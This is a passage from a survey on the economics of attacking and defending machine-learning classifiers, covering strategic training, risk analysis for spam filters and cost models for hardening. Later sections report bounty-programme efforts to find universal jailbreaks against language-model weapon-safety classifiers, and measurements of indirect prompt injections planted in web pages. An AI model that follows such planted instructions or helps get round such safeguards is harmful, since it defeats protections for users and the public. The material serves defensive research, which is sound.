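Ehrenberg and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They used ResNet18, a standard image network. "Across" attackers gain only when the network mistakes an animal for a vehicle or the reverse, and "within" attackers only when it mistakes one kind of animal for another or one kind of vehicle for another. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each network labelled correctly.

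| Training | Untouched | Across attacker | Within attacker | Any-error attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic, for across | 85.1 | 73.4 | not reported | 33.4 |
| Strategic, for within | 78.9 | not reported | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 49.6 | 45.5 |

Training for the across attacker gained 6.0 points over adversarial training when the defender had guessed the attacker's goal correctly, and 5.3 points on unaltered photographs. When the attacker wanted any error, the same training did 12.1 points worse than adversarial training, because it had done less to separate cats from dogs and this attacker also benefits when the model confuses them.

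These figures show how confident a defender should be before assuming that the attacker has a narrower goal. If attackers alter every photograph, the narrower training is better only if the probability of an any-error attacker is below about one third. It compares better as the share of altered photographs falls, and below about 30 per cent it makes fewer errors than adversarial training even against an any-error attacker. Below about 19 per cent, ordinary training does better than either against such an attacker. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that the choice of defence doesn't change the number of attacks.

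Guessing "within" gained only 2.9 points, because ordinary adversarial attacks already mostly confuse similar things. Some of that gain may be chance, since adversarial training of the same network scored about 2 points higher in another of the paper's experiments. The benefit also shrinks when the set includes nearly every possible error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels in 20 groups, about 95 per cent of possible errors cross between groups. Training for those errors gained 0.6 points with the ResNet18 network and lost 0.3 with VGG.

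To hedge against a wrong guess, the defender can train against the expected goal with probability 1 − ε and against a random goal from the set with probability ε. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on attackers with one target per true label. When the guess was right, the hedged network beat the adversarially trained one even at ε = 0.8. When the guess was wrong, a larger ε reduced the damage, but against the worst of these attackers even ε = 1 gave less protection than adversarial training. The hedge worked better when the guess was only partly wrong. If the defender expected an easily resisted attacker and met a different one who also wanted only across errors, the hedged network matched adversarial training once ε reached about 0.7.

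An attacker might also know which goals the defender has ignored. A VGG network trained against across attackers labelled 23.8 per cent of photographs correctly when attackers sought any within error, compared with 46.4 per cent after adversarial training and 0.1 per cent after ordinary training. The any-error attack left the same network's accuracy slightly higher, at 25.0 per cent, even though an attacker who gains from any error has more ways to succeed. The attack procedure must therefore have missed some errors it could have caused, so the true accuracies under attack may be lower than the measured ones.

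### Putting probabilities on the attacker's goals

An uncertainty set gives an unlikely goal the same influence as a likely one. A defender who can judge which goals are more likely can average over them instead of preparing for the worst case. Adversarial risk analysis does this and also models the attacker's beliefs.

Most of the games in earlier sections assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Bayesian games relax this by giving a player a hidden type, such as a spammer with high or low gains. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, use such a game for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective, and find that classifiers based on thresholds are still enough at equilibrium. But the standard solution requires both sides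 to share the same probabilities for the types. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, consider this unrealistic in security, where people hide what they know. Their method uses only the defender's own probabilities:

1. The defender describes the attacker's decision, including the available attacks, what each outcome is worth and what the attacker can observe. Anything the defender doesn't know gets a probability distribution.
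2. The defender draws many simulated attackers from these distributions and works out each one's best attack against every defence d under consideration. The share who choose attack a gives an estimate of p(a|d).
3. The defender chooses the d with the highest expected utility, Σ p(a|d) · u_D(d, a).

In the example of the filter with two settings, the strong attack was worth 10 and the mild one 4, and an attacker caught by the strict filter lost 2. Suppose the defender is now unsure of that loss, and thinks that two in ten attackers lose nothing when caught, six lose 2 and two lose 5. The defender announces how often the filter will be strict, and each simulated attacker picks the more profitable attack.

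| Filter is strict | Attackers who choose the strong attack | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 40% of the time | 8 in 10 | 6.8 |
| Just over 50% | 2 in 10 | 5.7 |
| Just over 60% | none | 5.8 |

The defender does best by being strict just over 50 per cent of the time and accepting that two attackers in ten will use the strong attack. A defender who prepared for the hardest attacker to deter would be strict 60 per cent of the time and lose 0.1 more. Planning for the average attacker, who loses 2.2 when caught, would be much worse. The defender would then be strict just over 49 per cent of the time, the six attackers who lose 2 when caught would also choose the strong attack, and the defender's loss would be 6.3.

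This example is easy because the attackers know how often the filter is strict. If they don't, the defender has to guess how often they think it is. Their beliefs depend on what they think the defender believes about them, and so on without end. Ríos Insua and colleagues end this regress at the level where the defender has no more information, and use a deliberately vague distribution there.

Naveiro and colleagues applied the method to spam in the experiment where the attacker could add one word to each message. The attacker gained 5 for a delivered message, lost 5 for a blocked one, and lost 0.5 for adding a word.

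| Filter and mail | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, untouched | 88.6% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, attacked | 76.1% | 50% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The new filter also had a lower false-positive rate, at 1.9 per cent. The printed false-positive rate for naive Bayes is 68 per cent, but its accuracy figures imply a rate of about 7 per cent. When the attacker could add two words on Ling-Spam, naive Bayes missed every spam message, while a faster version of the new filter missed 5.7 per cent.

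The conditions favoured the defender because the attacker's real gains and costs lay at the centre of the defender's distributions, and the distributions for the gains were so narrow that the defender knew them almost exactly. When the attacker's beliefs were also close to what the defender expected, the method did no better than a version that assumed exact knowledge, and allowing for too much uncertainty lowered accuracy.

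The filter also has to simulate attackers for every message that arrives. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) moves the simulation into training for neural networks and similar models. The result resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacks are based on the defender's beliefs about the attacker.

### Attackers who make mistakes

The simulated attackers above always find their best attack. According to *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021), real attackers may not, because of cognitive biases, partial knowledge or vague goals. Economists call this bounded rationality. A common model of it is quantal response, in which an attacker chooses option i with a probability proportional to e^(λUᵢ), where Uᵢ is the option's expected utility. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice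 approaches a best response. Mistakes are most common when they reduce the attacker's expected utility only slightly.

Such mistakes can cancel the benefit of a finely tuned defence. In the original two-setting example, a filter that was strict 51 per cent of the time made the mild attack slightly more profitable than the strong one, so the defender's loss was 5.53 if attackers always chose the more profitable attack. But the strong attack earns only 0.12 less, so at λ = 1 attackers still choose it 47 per cent of the time, and the loss rises to 5.95. A filter that is strict 60 per cent of the time gives a loss of 5.8 whatever the attacker does, so it is the better of the two if λ is below about 7.

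Much of the evidence comes from security games, in which a volunteer picks a target after seeing how well the defender guards each one. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, compared two ways of planning for human attackers. One used a form of quantal response in which people give their own weights to the reward, the penalty and the chance of being caught. The other, MATCH, has no model of human error but limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker departs from the best response. The quantal-response method did significantly better. Security intelligence experts played more rationally than workers recruited online. Even against the experts, the quantal-response method beat a defence that assumed perfect rationality, though its lead over MATCH was smaller.

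No model of error is generally accepted. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people make risky choices, holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and overweight small probabilities. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* confirmed that people distort probabilities, but not in the way the theory predicts.

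In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) apply prospect theory to people who change their features to be accepted. Loan applicants who give effort twice its true weight act as if acceptance were worth half as much, so a cut-off set for rational applicants rejects some qualified people. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. The opposite mistake, under-defence, occurs when people change their features more than a rational person would.

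Other models limit how many steps ahead a player thinks. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard definition. A level-0 player acts without thinking about the opponent, and a level-k player responds to an opponent at level k − 1. Suppose a level-0 attacker in the two-setting game uses the strong attack. A level-1 defender is then strict, a level-2 attacker switches to the mild attack, a level-3 defender is lax, and a level-4 attacker goes back to the strong attack. A defender who sees a strong attack can't tell whether the attacker is at level 0 or level 4.

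People in experiments usually think one or two steps ahead, even with plenty of time and something to write on, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). Language models have different limits, such as their computing budget and the amount of text they can take in. A defender who expects attackers to think one or two steps ahead may therefore misjudge an attacker who uses a language model.

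Studies of people with hacking skills are few and small. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, asked students to attack a website with eight planted flaws and analysed results from 17 of them. Those who tended to stop searching after an early success found 25 per cent fewer flaws. This is close to true by definition, since people who stop early usually find less. In a separate task, the students could keep their winnings or risk them on another attack, and loss aversion had no significant effect on their choices.

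Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, studied 33 security professionals who attacked a simulated company network. Scores on psychological tests predicted which techniques they used, but expertise did not. For instance, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking spent relatively more effort moving between machines inside the network and less on scanning it. However, the technique counts varied about 3.6 times as much as the statistical model allows, so its margins of error are too small. A common rough correction would nearly double them. None of the twelve individual effects would then be significant at the 5 per cent level, though the overall link would remain significant for two of the four tests. Neither study involved attacks on a learned system.

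### Whether a defender can know the goal

A defender may be unable to know in advance what an attacker will want. For example, a marketplace that expects sellers to inflate their own grades may instead face a seller who wants a rival's goods to look poor. Ehrenberg and colleagues accept that the more precisely a defender models the attacker's goals, the greater the risk of getting them wrong.

They reply that adversarial training also commits the defender to a threat model. It protects against alterations up to a chosen size, under a chosen measure of size, but may fail against larger alterations or those limited by a different measure. Practitioners disagree about whether the worst case is the right test, but those who use it must still specify which attacks it covers.

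Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, show how much the attacker's goal can matter. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones. Mistaking a sensitive item for an ordinary one cost the defender 200, and other errors cost between 1 and 5. They then attacked an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average cost |
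|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 |
| Towards random wrong labels | 57.0% | 8.44 |
| Towards higher expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 |

Both attackers want the defender to lose, but they define a loss differently. A defender who counted errors would rank the last attack as the milder of the two, although it did the most harm. When the network instead chose the label with the lowest expected cost, the average cost under that attack fell to 3.50, but accuracy also fell, to 49.2 per cent.

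Assuming that attackers have narrow goals is riskier than assuming they have broad ones. If all errors are equally harmful, a guarantee against the broadest goal also covers narrower ones, but a guarantee against a narrow goal may not cover broader ones. A narrower set of goals is easier to justify when the situation limits what attackers can gain, as when an employee tries to pass for a colleague with higher clearance.

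Past attacks can also provide evidence of what an attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to recover the utility matrices of simulated attackers who had one to three target labels for each true label. They recovered every entry from the wrong answers of an undefended network, but only 77 to 90 per cent from those of an adversarially trained network, because it resists many attacks. They recovered every entry for both networks when they used the exact alterations to the images, but a defender needs the original image to calculate an alteration, and a real attacker would normally send only the altered one.

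## Putting prices on attack and defence

A defender who knows what an attacker wants still can't tell whether the attack will happen, because it may cost more than it brings in. A defence may also cost more than it saves. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) combines both calculations in one model, the advanced adversarial classification game.

### A bill for each side

Each side's utility has three parts:

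utility = rewards − initial costs − running costs

The defender's initial costs include collecting and labelling data, training the model and hiring experts. The running costs are mainly the computing needed to classify each input. Some defences classify every input many times with random variations, which raises these costs by orders of magnitude. An attacker's initial costs might include training a substitute model to practise on, and the running costs are mainly the computing needed to alter each input.

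The attacker controls at most a certain share of the inputs and chooses whether to alter them. The defender simultaneously chooses between an ordinary model and a hardened one, which gets more altered inputs right but fewer clean ones.

For the attacker, the game gives the deterrence condition from the tram example, written in terms of success instead of detection. With r, f and c again standing for the reward for a success, the cost of a failure and the cost of an attempt, attacking pays if

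success rate > (c + f)/(r + f)

If failures go unpunished and attempts cost little, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the attacker gains from attacking almost any model. According to the paper, this is probably the usual case. The condition leaves out initial costs on the assumption that the attacker has to pay them before finding out whether an attack is worthwhile.

For the defender, it gives the break-even rule behind Goodfellow's 7.1 per cent, provided that both models cost the same to run and all errors are equally harmful. If hardening loses accuracy A on clean inputs and gains B on altered ones, it pays when

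share of inputs attacked > A/(A + B)

For a well-known network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the 2021 paper puts the threshold at about 17 per cent. Hardening lowered that network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The paper also compares four versions of another hardening method. The ordinary model was best when attackers altered less than about 10 per cent of inputs, one version was best between 10 and 30 per cent, and another was best above 30 per cent. The other two were never the best.

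The two conditions together determine the equilibrium:

| | Attacker controls a share below A/(A + B) | Attacker controls a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking pays against neither model** | no attacks, ordinary model | no attacks, ordinary model |
| **Attacking pays against the ordinary model only** | attacks, ordinary model | both sides randomise |
| **Attacking pays against both models** | attacks, hardened model not worth using | attacks, hardened model |

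When both sides randomise, the attacker alters a share A/(A + B) of the inputs, and the defender uses the ordinary model just often enough that attacks break even. According to the paper, this case probably matters little in practice, because a small change by one side gives the other a reason to stop randomising. The paper also suggests that attackers may control as little as 1 per cent of inputs, in which case the defender should keep the ordinary model even if all of those inputs are attacks.

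That advice depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. A threshold of 17 per cent means that hardening gains about 5 points of accuracy on altered inputs for each point it loses on clean ones. If attackers alter 1 per cent of inputs, hardening is therefore worthwhile once an error on an altered input does about 20 times as much harm as an error on a clean one. A fraud detector could easily meet that condition, since a missed theft may cost thousands of dollars, while a false positive may require one phone call.

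### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Setting up an attack costs 5,000, each attempt costs 0.1 and each success earns 2. An attacker who makes m attempts with success rate p earns

profit = m(2p − 0.1) − 5,000

| Success rate | Gain per attempt | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 15% | 0.2 | 25,000 |
| 5% or less | none | never breaks even |

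In this example, unlike in the 2021 game, the attacker can avoid the set-up cost by not attacking. An attacker who expects to make 20,000 attempts before the defender changes the system would earn 5,000 at a 30 per cent success rate but lose 1,000 at 15 per cent. A defence that cuts the success rate from 30 to 15 per cent deters every attacker who expects to make between 10,000 and 25,000 attempts, even though about one attempt in seven would still succeed.

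Now suppose each successful attack costs the defender 2, and the defence adds two errors per hundred clean inputs, at a cost of 1 each. If attackers keep attacking, the defence saves 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 per attacked input and costs 0.02 per clean input. With a share a of inputs attacked, it pays when

0.30a > 0.02(1 − a)

which means when a is above 6.25 per cent. If the defence drives all the attackers away, it saves the full 0.60 per attack, and the threshold falls to about 3.2 per cent. A defender who counts only the attacks that a defence blocks can therefore undervalue it by half.

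The defender could instead make attempts more expensive, for example by charging for queries. If an attempt costs 0.4, an attacker with a 30 per cent success rate gains 0.2 per attempt and needs 25,000 attempts to break even, the same as if the defence had halved the success rate. The model makes no extra errors on clean inputs, but honest users may have to pay too, and attacks that go ahead still succeed 30 per cent of the time. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* favours design choices of this general kind over hardening the model.

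The higher price can also lead both sides to randomise. Suppose attackers have already paid the set-up cost and control more than 6.25 per cent of inputs. An attempt costs 0.4 and earns 2 if it succeeds, so it is profitable only if the success rate is above 20 per cent. Attacking is therefore profitable against the ordinary model but not against the hardened one. In equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary model a third of the time, which makes the average success rate 20 per cent, and attackers alter 6.25 per cent of inputs.

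### Why weak attacks can be rational

In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues extended the game to any number of attacks and defences and to attackers with full, partial or very little knowledge of the system. Their experiments with three network designs, two training procedures and four attacks in several variations produced 300 data points, each with a model's accuracy, its robustness and both sides' computing costs. They then solved the game for a wide range of values of each parameter.

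They found that a rational attacker may choose cheap attacks that other researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice. One is the universal perturbation, an alteration that an attacker computes once and can add to any image. Another improves an alteration for only a few rounds, while a thorough attack would continue for many more. The attacker can run these rounds on the target or on a substitute model.

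The profit formula shows why such attacks can pay. In the invented example, a thorough attack with a 30 per cent success rate gains 0.5 per attempt. A quick version that succeeds 27 per cent of the time but costs only 0.01 per attempt gains 0.53. An attacker who wants money would therefore choose the quick version, although researchers who rank attacks by success rate would call the thorough one stronger. The quick version loses its advantage when successes are worth so much that computing costs hardly matter. If a success earned 2,000 instead of 2, the thorough attack would gain about 60 more per attempt than the quick one.

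### Whether to hide the system

Merkle and colleagues also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about their infrastructure. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the defender has hardened the model.

Their attacker can't query the target and has to prepare altered images on a substitute. In tests of nine attacks on 181 image models, attacks generally worked better when the substitute matched the target, so that both were hardened or both ordinary. For one of the more effective attacks, the target's error rates on ImageNet were:

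| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary substitute** | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| **Hardened substitute** | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender keeps the choice secret, at equilibrium they use an ordinary model 21.5 per cent of the time, and the error rate is 36.1 per cent. If they have to announce a fixed choice, they do best with the hardened model, and the error rate is 36.4 per cent. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the comparison for all nine attacks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Announcing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the announcement made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

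The effect is small because attackers can guess whether the target is hardened. In the ImageNet example, an attacker who doesn't know still uses a hardened substitute about 95 per cent of the time. The comparison is also one-sided, because the open defender has to commit to a single model while the secretive defender may randomise. In a zero-sum game like this one, a defender could announce the 21.5 per cent and lose nothing, as long as attackers couldn't tell which model would classify a given image.

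Cryptographers have long designed systems that keep one small secret and reveal the rest. Kerckhoffs advised in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy steals the whole system. Park and Park (2026) cite this principle in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* as an early argument against relying on secrecy, and offer the first game-theoretic model of why secrecy might backfire.

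In this model, some hackers are honest and report flaws so that the owner can fix them, while others are attackers who exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, and the first to find a flaw in it gets a reward. Examining a system is free unless it is closed. Attackers tend to value a flaw more than honest hackers do, since selling it can earn far more than reporting it.

Suppose a hacker has a 20 per cent chance of being the first to find a flaw in a crowded open system and a 60 per cent chance in a closed one that costs 1 to examine. The extra 40 percentage points are worth 1.6 to an attacker who values a flaw at 4, so the attacker pays the cost. They are worth only 0.6 to an honest hacker who values a flaw at 1.5, so secrecy deters the honest hacker, who would have helped and who stays with the open system instead.

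Park and Park prove that the finder of a flaw is more likely to be an attacker in a closed system than in an open one. A closed system might still be safer overall if nobody examined it, but they show that this advantage disappears when there are enough hackers and high rewards are sufficiently more common among attackers. If one in five hackers is an attacker, they calculate that an average of 6 hackers is enough in the most favourable case, where honest hackers value flaws half as much as attackers do on average. The figure rises to as many as 4,303 when the two groups value flaws almost equally, skill matters a lot and the closed system is expensive to examine. These are cautious upper limits, so fewer hackers may be enough.

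The two sides of this dispute make different assumptions about who studies the system. In the games that favour secrecy, only attackers do, and what they learn helps them attack it. Park and Park add honest hackers and measure security by who finds a flaw first. They assume that honest hackers' discoveries lead to repairs, but do not model the repairs.

It also matters who finds a flaw first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers find a certain flaw in an open system once a year on average and honest hackers find it four times a year. Secrecy lowers both rates to once every two years. The owner repairs the flaw if an honest hacker finds it first; otherwise, an attacker exploits it.

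| Time the system is in use | Attackers find the flaw first, open | Attackers find the flaw first, secret |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| One year | 20% | 32% |

Secrecy is better for a system that the defender replaces within about five months, because it delays everyone looking for flaws. Over longer periods openness is better, because honest hackers usually find the flaws before malicious ones do. So a defender might publish the design of a system meant to last for years but hide settings that change every week.

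Openness also helps less if the defender can't fix the flaws that honest hackers report. A programmer can often fix a reported software bug, but a report of one altered photograph helps the defender of an image classifier much less, since even the hardened models in Fenaux and colleagues' tests misjudged many other altered photographs. Park and Park acknowledge that repairs are already falling behind as AI tools speed up the discovery of flaws. They argue that this could strengthen their result by making honest work less rewarding. Attackers would then make a larger share of the discoveries. But slow repairs also weaken the case for openness, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been reported but not fixed.

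### What it took to break a safeguard

Anthropic has published figures on the attempts and hours needed to defeat one kind of language-model safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that monitor conversations with the company's Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers tried to find universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a field. The researchers counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

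| Safeguard | Attempts | Serious flaws | Attempts per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Checks answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The newer safeguards appear to be about two to four times as hard to break, but there were few successful attacks to compare. If the first two safeguards were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Testers found 8 serious flaws in 993,000 attempts on the three newer versions combined, and chance would produce that large an improvement over the older version about one time in twenty. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although testers learn from their failures. The questions and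 the payments to testers also changed between some tests.

Testers found four attacks that got the older version to answer all eight questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. They found one such attack on the second safeguard, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The effort needed to break a safeguard therefore depends on who is trying, and a test with one group may overstate it for a more skilled group.

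Counting only successful testers' hours also understates what an attacker should expect to spend. The one serious flaw in the production version took 30 hours to find, but testers spent a total of over 1,700 hours on that version. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the successful search cost $1,500 and all the searches together about $85,000. An attacker who doesn't know whether they will succeed should plan for something closer to the larger figure.

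No tester found an attack that made the production version answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. If testers find such attacks at a constant average rate, 1,700 hours without one is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to one every 570 hours or so. A well-funded group could afford that much work.

Attacks may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack on the older safeguard and 32.3 per cent with another. In the utility formula, this lowers the reward for success, so a safeguard can make attacks less worthwhile even when they get past it. But the drop varied so much between the two attacks that a defender can't rely on it, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that preserve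 more of the model's ability.

### What the safeguard costs

The first version of this safeguard, which Anthropic described in 2025, added 23 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. In the 2026 tests, checking answers together with questions made the safeguard about 50 per cent more expensive than the older version. The researchers then cut its cost by a factor of 5.4, partly by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to a larger one.

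The production version costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the one that checked everything with the larger classifier. Its first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal signals the language model already produces while writing an answer. If the older version in the tests added the same 23 per cent to computing costs as the 2025 one, these ratios imply that the production version adds a little under 1 per cent. In a trial where the production version monitored real conversations without blocking them, it flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

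The price of a defence is fixed in the 2021 game, but here engineers reduced both the computing the safeguard needed and its refusal rate, and tests showed no sign that it had become easier to break. A safeguard that was calculated not to be worth using in 2025 could therefore be worth using a year later.

The break-even formula shows what the lower refusal rate is worth. Suppose one conversation in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and the safeguard stops every such attempt. At a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent, it wrongly refuses about 3,800 conversations for each attempt it stops. At the newer safeguard's rate of 0.05 per cent, it wrongly refuses about 500. Apart from computing costs, the newer safeguard is worth using if stopping one attempt matters more than avoiding 500 wrongful refusals. Most people would accept either rate to prevent a mass-casualty attack, but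 a company might use the same method against lesser harms, such as requests for help with petty fraud, only at the lower rate.

### The prices that are missing

The one-in-a-million figure is invented because the real share of attacks is hard to measure. The 2021 game has the same problem. Its main advice depends on the share of inputs attackers control, which, according to the paper, neither side knows in practice. Defenders can count the attacks they detect, but the ones they miss are among the most important for the calculation.

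The harm from a successful attack is also uncertain. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) estimates business losses by running many simulations with assumed ranges for the likelihood and impact of attacks. A company can use the results to see how uncertain its losses are under those assumptions, but not to check whether the ranges are right.

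The published hours for attackers come from testers who reported their own time and worked for payment under a company's rules. Cunningham and colleagues did not price the automated tools the outside experts used. The figures also measure the cost of discovering an attack, and someone who copies a published attack may pay almost nothing. If a search costs $85,000 and 1,000 people use the result before the defender blocks it, the average cost is $85 per person.

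Refusal rates have a similar gap, because they count wrongful refusals without measuring how much harm each one does. A chemistry student who rewords a question and gets an answer loses a minute, while a researcher who gives up on the tool may lose weeks of useful work, but each counts as one refusal.

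## What attackers of deployed systems do

The cost models predict that attackers use the cheapest method that works, even when a stronger one exists. This prediction is hard to check because attackers seldom publish their methods and companies seldom disclose the attacks they detect. The main historical evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at two universities and three companies.

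A gradient is a list of numbers that measures how much a small change to each part of an input would change a model's output. In many laboratory attacks, an attacker who knows a neural network's parameters uses the gradient to adjust an input step by step towards one that the network gets wrong.

### Spam on Facebook

A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of checks. The automation layer checks for scripts and bots, the access layer for fake or stolen accounts, and the activity layer for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users, for example by acting too fast. Only the application layer checks the content itself, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack.

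This hinders the attacker in Lowd and Meek's model, who can submit any input and see whether it passes. The automation layer stops rapid series of queries, and a spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked a post. Suppose there are four layers and each can be beaten by only one of ten tricks. A spammer who learned which layer had blocked each attempt would need at most 40 attempts, but one who learned only that the post failed might have to try all 10,000 combinations.

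Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam each layer of the system stops, so their description shows why query attacks on it are difficult but not how well the defence works.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures to find out whether laboratory-style attacks occur in practice. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a security company whose detector compares screenshots of web pages with the sites that phishers imitate.

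In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most imitated sites, it was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, until they had 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. They discarded the rest because the pages were merely unfamiliar, such as those with a company's new logo. The 100 pages used these tactics, some of them several at once:

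| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Most of these tactics stop software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None requires computing a model's gradients. This fits the prediction that attackers choose methods that take little effort, but it doesn't show that phishers weigh the effort of different methods, because a phisher who just copied others would produce the same pages.

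The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss a perfect attack, which would make the detector confident that the page was harmless.

### What a contest rewarded

The third case is a 2021 contest. Contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same in a browser but seven detectors all rated it less than 10 per cent likely to be phishing. Four teams succeeded with every page, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent to the detectors.

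| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

Testing all ten pages on all seven detectors once takes 70 queries. The winners used less than five times that many, the fewest of any contestant. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days, while the two winners finished on the last day. Nobody recorded the hours each team worked. If a day's work costs $300 and the winners worked one day more than the third-placed contestant, each of the 288 queries they saved cost them more than a dollar.

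The teams were responding to the contest's incentives. The winners reported that they had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the dates don't fit it well. Skilled labour is expensive for a real phisher, but making many queries may be easy, so a phisher might prefer the fourth team's method, which was automated and probably took little human effort.

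Expertise also beat sophisticated algorithms in a malware contest the year before. The winning attackers hid each malicious program inside another program, and all 50 of their samples got past every detector, including the winning defence, which stopped 77 per cent of the malware submitted.

### What researchers studied instead

Apruzzese and colleagues compared these cases with all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning systems that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89 per cent tested only neural networks, 63 per cent used images, and 80 per cent experimented on benchmarks instead of real systems. Only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. More than a quarter never mentioned costs, and those that measured them often left out human time and skill.

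*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a later review of attacks on data in tables, also found that researchers concentrated on how well an attack worked and often gave less attention to practical questions. Only 15 studies tested whether inputs that fooled one model also fooled others.

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that every threat model should include costs for both sides. The defender estimates how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's gain with the attacker's cost. The defender then combines this likelihood with the damage the attack would do to get the risk, and builds a countermeasure if the risk justifies its cost. This is simpler than the games in earlier sections, because the defender estimates the likelihood once and doesn't work out how attackers would respond to the countermeasure.

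They also point out that the company that builds a detector often doesn't suffer when it fails. If ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains what the customer loses, but the detector's maker may lose almost nothing and may even earn a fee for helping with the recovery. Anderson's banks similarly had little incentive to prevent fraud when their customers bore the cost.

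### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the new evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions for a language model in a web page or document. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for such instructions on 1.2 billion web pages from an October 2025 archive. They searched for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and then reviewed the matches to remove harmless ones, such as tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387, and some injections had several aims:

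| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keep it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
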